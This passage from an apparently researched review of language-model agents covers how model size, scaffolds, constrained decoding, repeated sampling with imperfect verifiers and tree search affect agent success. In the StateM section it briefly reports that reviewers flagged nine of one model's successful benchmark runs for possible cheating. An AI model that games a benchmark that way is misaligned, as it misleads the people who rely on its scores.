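Under the gate, the agent made all 467 changes after verification, and it succeeded about as often as in the plain loop. Code can enforce a rule like this reliably because it only has to check one fact when the call is made. To manage the whole conversation, code has to infer what the model is doing, and the inference is often wrong.

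### Size and robustness

In the AgentFloor results, some smaller models did better than larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at every level. It got 24% of single tool calls right, while the smaller model got 84%. On tasks with several sources, the best open model was Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 4 billion parameters and scored 36%.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found the same among much larger models. Roig read 900 records of agents at work, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines of text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. These are the models' scores on the full benchmark, plus the score of one earlier model:

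| Model | Total parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 32B | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B | 92.2% |

DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture and number of parameters, but V3.1 fails about a fifth as often. V3 barely beats a model one-twentieth its size. Roig credits V3.1's later training on agent work, though developers publish too little about their training to show which part was responsible.

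All of these models are well above the size at which agents fail to start, and Roig found the same four kinds of failure in the three whose records he read. The models acted before checking, such as by guessing the names of database columns. If the requested company was missing from a database, they sometimes used one with a similar name. Irrelevant tables led them to make mistakes. They also tended to fail when they had to handle a lot of data or a series of errors. Even DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied order values by a price from an irrelevant table in 10 of 30 runs on one task, though the order values were already the revenue it needed.

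The models differed most in how they responded to errors. When DeepSeek V3.1 got a total of zero, it often checked whether zero could be right. Granite once left out a closing brace in a tool call and failed to repair it in 19 further attempts. In another run, its Python code kept failing, so it ran a one-line program to test whether Python worked at all. The test succeeded, but Granite stopped using Python anyway and wrote down a wrong total. Roig concludes that recovering from errors predicts success better than getting things right the first time. This conclusion comes from reading transcripts, not from a statistical test, but it fits what Kwa and colleagues saw when they compared GPT-4 with o1.

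The larger models in Roig's study mostly share the same faults, but differ in how often they commit them and whether they recover. The smallest models also have other faults, which can end a run before the model has a chance to recover.

### Floors created by the test

Some failures that seem to show a model is too small are caused mainly by the test setup. When Lim and colleagues first ran their three small models, none completed more than 1% of the tasks, and 79% of Gemma 4's output was malformed. The cause was a default setting in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, that limited the context window to 4,096 tokens. This left about 2,050 tokens for the prompt after space for the reply, but a typical prompt was about 5,500 tokens long. Ollama cut off the excess, including the bank's policy and the tool descriptions, and recorded this only as a warning in a log file.

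When the researchers raised the limit to 32,768 tokens, the malformed output disappeared and success rose to between 4% and 6.5%. The lower limit had caused the malformed output but few of the failures. AgentFloor and the invoice study also ran their open models through Ollama, so the same setting is worth checking there.

In AgentFloor, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model failed all five attempts at a long planning task that involved buying a bundle of products. It made the right tool calls and reached an answer, but wrote the answer as text instead of passing it to the submission tool. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction that it must call that tool, it succeeded in all five attempts. The same instruction did not help four other models, including GPT-5, because they went wrong before they had anything to submit.

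On a database task, Granite 4 Small kept guessing at table names and succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When the task included one more sentence telling it to look at the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30.

Other suspicious results have no confirmed explanation. Mistral Small 3.2 got 93% of single calls right but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch between the model's tool-call format and the one the software accepts. Their test ignores calls written in the model's ordinary text, so a formatting problem can look like an inability to act. FunctionGemma's scores of zero may have a similar cause. Its runs averaged 0.4 seconds, and it scored zero even without tools, a condition in which a model with about twice as many parameters scored 80%.

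Scoring can also mislead. GPT-5 scored 80% on tasks without tools only because a keyword check didn't recognise the technical terms it used in one summary-writing task. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the test isn't at fault, since smaller models passed. But those models may have copied the source's wording, and a check that rejects a sound paraphrase doesn't measure competence.

The choice of model for the simulated customer can also change the result. Qwen3.5 Flash broke the bank's verification rule in 10% of tasks when DeepSeek V4 Pro played the customer, and in 32% when a weaker model did.

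### Which failures look like a real floor

Wrong formats, missing submissions and guessed table names are poor evidence that an agent needs a model above some minimum capability, because a single instruction or a corrected setting eliminated several of these errors. Any such minimum is low for short tasks with an obvious next step. In AgentFloor, a 3-billion-parameter model reliably exceeded 80% success on single tool calls, and a 2-billion-parameter model reliably exceeded 70% on chains of two calls.

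Branching and combining sources are better candidates for a capability floor. No open model reliably reached 60% on these tasks, and the extra planning prompt made results worse. Still, the floor doesn't correspond to a particular model size, since the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 40% on branching and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 36%. We can't use the long planning tasks to locate a floor, because every model tested falls short on them in this scaffold, including GPT-5, which failed 90% of them.

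The banking tasks provide the strongest evidence that models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters can be too weak for a particular kind of work. The models had the right documents and, after the correction, a large enough context window, but they almost never got as far as changing an account. Lim and colleagues ran the small models only in the plain loop, so their experiment doesn't support their stronger claim that such models are not yet viable for this work under any orchestration. Gumaan's result suggests that blocking repeated calls would not be enough. But a scaffold could also look up the customer and carry out the identity check itself, which would take the agent past the point where Gemma 4 made the same call 27 times.

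## How much of an agent's success comes from the scaffold

People who build agents disagree about what to fix when an agent with a weak model fails. Some hold that the model determines what the agent can do and that scaffolds change the result only slightly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) concludes that better agents will require changes to the base model rather than more work on scaffolds. Others think that a model often seems weak because its scaffold was designed for a stronger model. *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, by the developer itayinbarr, points out that coding scaffolds rely on the model to keep track of a plan, recover from bad edits and decide when to stop thinking, so a small model may fail because it lacks those skills rather than programming ability.

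The disagreement affects how accurately a test can locate the competence floor. A test in one reasonable scaffold will locate it fairly well if scaffolds matter little, but could put it much too high if the match between model and scaffold matters a lot.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Ordinary leaderboards can't show how much of an agent's success comes from its scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that agents compared on SWE-bench differ in model, scaffold and settings at the same time. For example, an agent that generates 40 mediocre patches and picks the best may outscore one that writes better patches but submits the first one it writes.

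The best way to measure how much a scaffold contributes is to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Suppose a strong model scores 80% in scaffold A and 70% in scaffold B, and a weak model scores 40% and 30%. Changing the model then changes the score by 40 points, and changing the scaffold changes it by 10. But if the weak model scores 30% in A and 60% in B, switching from A to B lowers the strong model's score by 10 points and raises the weak model's by 30, so the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is what people mean by scaffold–model fit. Detecting it requires at least two models and two scaffolds.

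Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for such interactions in existing results. They analysed 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, though each benchmark used only two or three of the scaffolds and many combinations were missing. For each benchmark, they estimated how far its ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new scaffolds:

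$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{J} + \dfrac{V_{\text{fit}}}{K} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{JK}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to consistent differences between models, $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance from models being suited to different tasks, $V_{\text{fit}}$ is the variance from models being suited to different scaffolds, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. The benchmark has $J$ tasks and $K$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except $V_{\text{fit}}/K$, which only adding scaffolds can reduce.

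$R$ ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks. It was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Scaffold–model fit must therefore contribute more than five times as much variance to scores on that benchmark as lasting differences between models do. On CORE-Bench Hard, a set of scientific programming tasks, different scaffolds ranked the models in much the same order. The estimates for single benchmarks are very uncertain.

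When all nine benchmarks were pooled, there was about a 50% probability that models contribute more variance than scaffolds, so we can't tell from these data which matters more. But the scaffold probably has more influence than the model on which particular tasks get solved (84% probability). Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without increasing the number it solves.

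### Results that favour the model

Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B in two scaffolds on simulated research problems from eight scientific domains. In nearly every environment, the gap between the best and worst models was larger than the gap between the two scaffolds. The researchers also measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions and used the results to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the prediction explained, the environment and the breadth of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

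The 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds in general, because both scaffolds were plain agent loops. One was ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the other used structured tool calls. The models differed far more, since they included versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 released 13 months apart. Even if models and scaffolds varied equally, the range across three models would tend to be about 1.5 times as wide as the range across two scaffolds.

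Another experiment in the study is stronger evidence that the model matters. The researchers gave agents part of an earlier successful run, including the tool calls, results and reasoning. On problems with a known procedure, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A scaffold that only helps with the first steps would probably not help much on these problems.

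*Exgentic*, as summarised in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks. The choice of model explained more of the overall variation in results than architecture did, though architecture still mattered for any given model.

### Five models in three scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds, after registering predictions in advance. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones.

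The simplest scaffold was ReAct. In the planner–actor–rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools and reviews the answer, then repeats the cycle if it finds a fault. In the planner–executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools, then follows it in a new prompt.

| Model | Questions | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Easier | 46% | 48% | 23% |
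| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Easier | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Easier | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easier | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | Easier | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Harder | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harder | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | Harder | 76% | 78% | 82% |

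The largest gap for a single model is 28 points, for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The results contradict Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. A poor scaffold may waste more of a capable model's ability when the task is hard, or the easier questions may leave strong models too little room to improve.

The 28-point gap is less certain than it looks because the table leaves out runs that ended when a software fault affected Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. The fault occurred after the software removed older material from the prompt, which happens in long runs, so the missing runs may have been harder than average. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including an interactive browser instead of web search.

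Comparing the planner–actor–rater and planner–executor scaffolds is fairer because they had identical tools, and the result is different. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Its score with planner–executor is half its score with planner–actor–rater on both sets of questions. Each of the other models scores within about four points of itself across the two scaffolds, except Gemini on the harder questions. Starace doesn't establish why. One possibility is that Haiku writes poor plans before it has seen any results, and the planner–executor scaffold never prompts it to revise them.

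The same table also supports the view that the model matters more. In each scaffold, the best model scores at least 33 points higher than the worst on the harder questions. Haiku's best score on those questions is 51%, just below the lowest score of any other model.

A smaller crossed experiment gave the opposite result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Within any one scaffold, the models differed by at most three tasks, but GPT-4o completed ten tasks in its best scaffold and six in its worst. The models' ranking also changed with the scaffold. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a few lucky runs could account for much of these differences.

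### How much a better scaffold can add

To test little-coder, a scaffold designed for small models, itayinbarr ran Qwen3.5-9B, compressed to fit on a laptop, on 225 programming exercises in six languages. The model solved 19.1% of them in Aider, an existing coding scaffold, and an average of 45.6% over two runs in little-coder.

Little-coder handles several jobs that larger models can do without help. It blocks writes that would overwrite an existing file and instructs the model to edit the file instead. This happened on about 57% of the exercises. About once per exercise, it cuts off the model's reasoning after 2,048 tokens and makes the model start on the code. It also repairs malformed tool calls, stops repetitive loops, and adds short notes on tools and algorithms when they seem relevant.

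Of the 225 exercises, the model solved 69 only in little-coder and 11 only in Aider, and it failed 113 in both. But the gain may not all come from little-coder suiting small models better. Both scaffolds allowed two attempts, but Aider used one model call for each, while little-coder ran a loop of up to 20 turns and spent more than twice as long on the exercises it failed. itayinbarr didn't switch off the features one at a time or try a larger model in little-coder. A larger model might have gained just as much, which would make little-coder a better scaffold in general rather than a better fit for small models.

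In the *ReCreate* comparison, the best of five GPT-4o scaffolds solved 147 of 300 software issues. The other four solved between 102 and 119 each, so luck is unlikely to explain the best one's lead. At least one of the five solved 184 issues, 37 more than the best scaffold alone, or 12 points. That gain is weaker evidence that different scaffolds bring out different abilities, because running the same scaffold again can also solve new tasks, and *ReCreate* doesn't report repeated runs. The two little-coder runs used the same scaffold but had different outcomes on 21% of the exercises. At least one of the two runs solved 56%, ten points more than the average run.

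*ReCreate* also had Claude Opus 4.5 study records of GPT-5 mini's runs and revise its scaffold. The average score across 13 sets of tasks was 66%, compared with 61% for the best competing method. One fault Opus found was that the agent sometimes saved its code changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding a check before submission fixed this and raised the pass rate by over 2%. When GPT-5 mini revised the scaffolds itself, they were worse than human-designed ones in most domains. A weak model may therefore need a stronger model or a person to write a scaffold that suits it.

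Strong models benefit from better scaffolds too. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that divides work into phases such as planning, implementation and review. The agent has to pass checks, which can include running tests, before it moves to the next phase. If it tries to stop early, the scaffold sends it back with a list of what remains. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with StateM, compared with a public reference score of 83.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 84.9% to 95.3%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 76.7% to 85.4%. In the reference scaffold, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added less than two points.

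These gains may overstate how much StateM would help on other tasks. The reference scores came from earlier public submissions, which Qin and colleagues didn't rerun under matched conditions. They also developed the phases and checks from failures on Terminal-Bench itself. Reviewers flagged nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's successful runs for possible cheating, and without those its score is 93.3%. On held-out office tasks, after Qin and colleagues had tuned the checks on separate examples, GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose only from 84.7% to 85.2%.

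*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tested whether stronger models can work out good procedures for themselves, making specialised scaffolds unnecessary. On ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold designed for its puzzle games still beat a general one, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The general agent already had instructions about when to restart a game. Moving that decision from the model to a script closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, so the agent had the right instructions but didn't apply them reliably.

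### When the scaffold changes the cost

A scaffold can also affect cost far more than success. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* tested agents on a single GitHub task, which required them to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, save the change, open a pull request and count some files. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed the task at least once under each of seven scaffolds, and in ten of the twelve configurations tried. The researchers had discarded an earlier version of the task because most agents couldn't do it, so the high success rate partly reflects their choice of task.

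In its successful runs, the 27-billion-parameter model read as few as 17,416 tokens, in a minimal scaffold called Tau, and as many as 2.4 million, over 108 tool calls in Codex with descriptions of 44 GitHub tools attached to every request. This 139-fold difference depends on a single run. Without that run, the difference is 23-fold, almost the same as the 24-fold difference for GLM-5.2, a larger open model. The 139-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that small models are especially sensitive to the scaffold.

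With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model would have completed the task in only two of the seven scaffolds.

### Whether weaker models gain more

The studies disagree partly because they include different models and scaffolds. If an experiment compares very different models in similar scaffolds, the model will seem to matter most, and vice versa. Most of these studies also use models that can already act, so they measure how much a scaffold helps once a model has that minimum ability. A scaffold that helps these models a lot may still do nothing for a model that can't take the first step.

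The size of a gain also depends on where the model starts. Suppose any unrepaired error ruins a task and a better scaffold halves the rate of such errors. When errors are rare, a success rate of $s$ then rises to about $\sqrt{s}$, because

$$(1-\varepsilon/2)^n \approx \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^n}$$

| Success before | Success after halving fatal errors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
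| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 19% | 44% | 25 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 83% | 91% | 8 |

Little-coder's rise from 19% to 46% and StateM's from 83% to 92% are both close to what this arithmetic predicts for a scaffold that halves the errors. Gains of 26 and 9 points could therefore come from equally large improvements in reliability, though the arithmetic doesn't show that either scaffold actually halved the errors. The same improvement adds the most points when a model starts with a success rate of about 25%, and fewer when it starts higher or lower. So there is no general answer to whether weaker models gain more points, even if every model's reliability improves equally.

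The experiments don't consistently show that stronger or weaker models gain more from a scaffold either. StateM eliminated 69% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only 37% of the weaker Luna's. On GAIA's harder questions, replacing ReAct with the planner–actor–rater scaffold helped Opus more than Haiku. Yet the 9-billion-parameter model in little-coder more than doubled its score, and *Three Roles, One Model* reported that a scaffold roughly doubled the success of an 8-billion-parameter model.

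The work a scaffold requires of the model may matter more than the scaffold's complexity. Haiku did badly when it had to plan without tools. Karmakar and Chatterjee's planning prompt hurt a small model far more than a larger one. Khanal and colleagues' notepad and Lim and colleagues' state machine also did more harm than good. Little-coder, by contrast, mostly reduces the model's work by protecting files and fixing badly formatted tool calls.

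A task-general scaffold can take over such chores because they are much the same in every task. Deciding what to do after a surprising result is harder for it to take over, because the right choice depends on the task. If a model is poor at making these choices, the scaffold should help it less as tasks require more of them. Search and verifiers might still help by letting the model try several options and rejecting the bad ones.

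The crossed experiments didn't use small enough models to test whether the apparent capability floor comes from scaffolds that suit small models poorly. Khanal and colleagues' smallest model had 8 billion parameters, and their second scaffold gave it extra work. Gumaan tried several changes to the loop with a half-billion-parameter model, but had no larger model for comparison. None of these studies crossed models from half a billion to 4 billion parameters with scaffolds built to suit them. Karmakar and Chatterjee's branching tasks would be a good place to start, since small models already manage single tool calls but usually fail when the next step depends on a result. If a scaffold like little-coder brought a 1-billion-parameter model close to a 30-billion-parameter one on those tasks, poor fit between model and scaffold would explain much of the apparent floor. If it fixed the malformed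 calls and the model still chose the wrong next step, the floor would be much harder to attribute to the scaffold.

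## Search, verifiers and constrained output as substitutes for competence

Software can prevent a weak model from writing a malformed tool call, let it attempt a problem fifty times, or undo a step that went badly. A more competent model would need less of this help. These methods don't add knowledge to the model, so they can reduce the competence it needs only where it already has some chance of proposing a correct answer or action.

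### Constrained decoding

Software can edit a model's next-token probabilities before it picks a token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token $s$ as

$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z}$$

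where $P(s)$ is the model's own probability for the token and $Z$ is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a user asks for a 30-minute meeting, and the calendar tool requires the duration to be a whole number. The model has written this much of the call:

`{"tool": "create_calendar_event", "duration_minutes": `

It might then assign these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
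|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (to write "30" as text) | 50% | No | 0% |
| `30` | 30% | Yes | 67% |
| `180` | 15% | Yes | 33% |
| `half` | 5% | No | 0% |

The allowed tokens total 45%, so the mask divides their probabilities by 0.45. The call now always has a number in the right place, but the chance of booking a three-hour meeting has more than doubled along with the chance of the correct number. Without the mask, more than half of the calls would have produced an error message that the agent could have responded to. With it, a third of the calls book a meeting of the wrong length without producing an error.

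Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of their outputs matched the required format, and with constraints all of them did. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraints corrected every price. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 on content with constraints, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.78 without them and 0.99 with them.

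Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model always wrote only the search call. The format allowed output with a single call, so there were no invalid tokens to mask. The 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Masking also doesn't ensure that a model picks the right tool. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), models that could output only real function names still picked the wrong one 24.5% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 9.5% at 7 billion. Models that already write valid calls gain nothing from masking. Enforcing the format changed accuracy by 0.0 points for the Llama and Mistral models in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026).

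### Does masking make answers worse?

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing the output format greatly reduced accuracy on a calendar task like the one above. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 200 calls with only a prompt asking for JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and another 200 with the format enforced. All 400 were valid, but the meeting was correct in 91.5% of the calls written with the prompt alone and in 48.0% of those written with enforcement. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, including a 30-minute meeting that became 180 minutes.

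Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the format allows that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by $Z$, the total probability of all allowed tokens. Since $Z$ is never more than 1, this can't lower the probability of any token in the correct answer. In their experiments with eleven open models, masked output was generally as good as free output or better when the prompt and the expected format were the same.

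The likely explanation is that Ray's enforced format ruled out something harmless. The model's unconstrained output was already valid, so a mask that allowed that output would have changed nothing. The enforcing software may have required different spacing or field order, which would leave the model continuing from less familiar text. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000", the mask blocks the comma, and the model adds an extra zero, producing 890000. Ray also found that one model's accuracy depended on which program enforced the format.

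A more general problem is that asking for a specific format can itself lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that most of the loss in open models appears once the prompt requests structured output, whether or not software enforces it. The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and then format the result. In a small test by Ray with four models, accuracy was 26.8% when the model had to answer directly in the format and 40.7% when it solved the problem first. Recent closed models largely avoid the loss.

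Masking can also make a model worse at declining to use a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters a list of ten tools and told them to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Restricting the output to the ten names and "None" made the models better at choosing a tool when one fitted, but correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Constraints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool-selection score from 49.5% to 78.1%, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 83.6% to 60.9% on a test where sometimes no tool was suitable.

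Constrained decoding prevents the mechanical errors of small agents. Granite 4 Small failed 19 times to supply a missing brace, and a mask that blocked invalid tokens would have forced it to include one. A mask could also force a tool call from the models that answered in prose when they should have acted, but it can't determine when a tool call is appropriate.

### Many attempts and a perfect verifier

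Some models can follow the required format but usually get the answer wrong. Repeated sampling runs such a model many times, with some randomness, and uses a verifier to pick out a correct answer.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability $q$ and attempts are independent. An attempt fails with probability $1-q$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

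$$1-(1-q)^k$$

A model with a success rate $q$ of 5% has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in $k$ = 50 attempts, and a perfect verifier would find it.

This calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is right on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. The formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the model's success rate on each problem instead gives 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. Similarly, an average success rate of 5% can mean 5% on every task, or 50% on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the rest. In the second case, fifty attempts per task would still solve only a tenth of the tasks.

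Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to repeated sampling with *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an existing coding scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The 56% figure counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Matching it in practice would require a perfect verifier, because a programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests.

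Much weaker models also gained from repeated attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. But none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

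Suppose the verifier passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 5% of the time ($q$ = 5%), 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The verifier passes all 50 right answers and about 48 of the wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only 51% of the time. More attempts don't raise that percentage, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportions.

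In general, if a verifier passes a fraction $\tau$ of right answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is

$$\frac{\tau q}{\tau q + f(1-q)}$$

Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a right answer is this share multiplied by the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers passes. The same imperfect verifier is much more useful to a strong model than to a weak one:

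| Right on one attempt | 50 attempts, perfect verifier | 50 attempts, verifier passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 9% |
| 5% | 92% | 51% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The verifier could raise the model's accuracy from 5% to 90% only if it passed no more than about 0.6% of wrong answers. Proof checkers are that reliable, but language models acting as judges are not. Iyengar analysed eight such judges on mathematics problems, and the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for others. The last column below applies the formula to a model that is right 5% of the time.

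| Verifier for mathematics answers | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight language-model judges, picked at random | 93% | 51% | 9% |
| Another language-model verifier | 84% | 34% | 12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model | 61% | 2% | 62% |

AceMath-7B-RM is by far the best choice here, even though it rejects 39% of right answers, because it passes only 2% of wrong ones. Another attempt can replace a right answer that the verifier rejects, but nothing later corrects a wrong answer that it passes. The 2% figure may be optimistic, since researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones. Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help, because a third of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data got past at least six of the eight judges.

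Software tests also let errors through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled solutions to short programming problems, used each problem's few original tests as the verifier, and then checked the passing solutions against a much larger set of tests. One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

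Solutions that passed verification were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Too many attempts could even do harm, because the early ones solve the easy problems, and passing answers to the hard problems that remain are more likely to be wrong. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

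On the same problems, Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and harder to catch. The weak model still does worse overall because it produces so many more wrong solutions.

A verifier that rejects good work can be worse for an agent than no verifier. In Iyengar's data, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent resolved 32.5% of software issues in a single attempt. The rate fell to 25.1% when the agent submitted only patches that a language-model verifier approved, because it had no second attempt to replace the rejected ones.

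### Searching over actions

Repeating a whole task is inefficient when the task is long. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model proposes the right action 70% of the time. A complete run succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at least one of five runs succeeds 13% of the time. If the model instead proposes five independent actions at each step and a perfect scorer picks the best, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time and the whole task 98% of the time. Both methods use about fifty proposals. Scoring actions at each step catches errors before they can ruin the run, so it compensates for the model's lack of foresight, which repeating the whole task does little to correct.

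Tree search applies this idea to agents. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tried it on VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classifieds and forum sites. One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, GPT-4o added one can, returned to the home page and lost track of what it was doing. With search, the scaffold works through a cycle:

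1. It selects the most promising page from a list of those it has reached but not yet examined.
2. It scores that page. A model receives the task and the screenshots so far and judges whether the task is complete (1), on the way to success (0.5) or failing (0). The score is the average of 20 such judgments.
3. It expands the page by asking the agent's model for 20 next actions, keeping the five most common, and trying each one. The resulting pages go on the list with the score of the page they came from.
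4. It backtracks by resetting the website and replaying the actions that lead to the next most promising page.

The cycle ends when a page scores high enough or the scaffold has examined 20 pages. The agent then takes the path to the best page found. In the fruit task, this let it abandon the home page, search the shop for the second can and add it.

| Agent's model | Benchmark | Without search | With search |
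|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | WebArena | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% |

All of these agents could take at most five actions. Search can require up to 20 times as many model calls, but it helped more than a longer run did. Without search, the Llama agent reached only 9.8% on VisualWebArena when it could take 30 actions.

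GPT-4o scored the pages for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so part of the improvement may be due to GPT-4o's competence rather than search. The result therefore doesn't show that search lowers the floor for models of that size. The quality of the scorer matters. On 200 of the tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 30.0% with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model as scorer, 37.0% with GPT-4o as scorer, and 43.5% when the benchmark revealed which pages were successes.

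### Steps that cannot be undone

Backtracking in this experiment worked because the websites were copies that the researchers could reset. On a real shopping site, trying five actions to see which is best might place five orders. Search needs either actions the agent can undo or a simulator where it can try actions safely. Coding agents often meet this requirement, since they can work on a copy of the project and restore an earlier version.

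*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a search scaffold for websites where some actions are permanent. The scaffold treats scrolling and following links as safe, and postpones clicks on buttons that might submit or delete something. After each action it checks the browser's network traffic, because requests that send or delete data usually signal a permanent change. If the action was permanent, the scaffold discards the earlier part of the search tree and starts searching again from the current page. Before returning to an earlier page, it tests the route in a separate browser tab, and abandons that route if the pages no longer look the same.

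With GPT-4o, this agent completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 19.2% in Koh and colleagues' experiment. But its scaffold also filters out invalid actions and varies the prompt to get more diverse ones, and an agent without tree search had already reached 45.7%. The safeguards rely on guesses from button labels and network traffic, so they reduce the risk of a harmful step but don't eliminate it.

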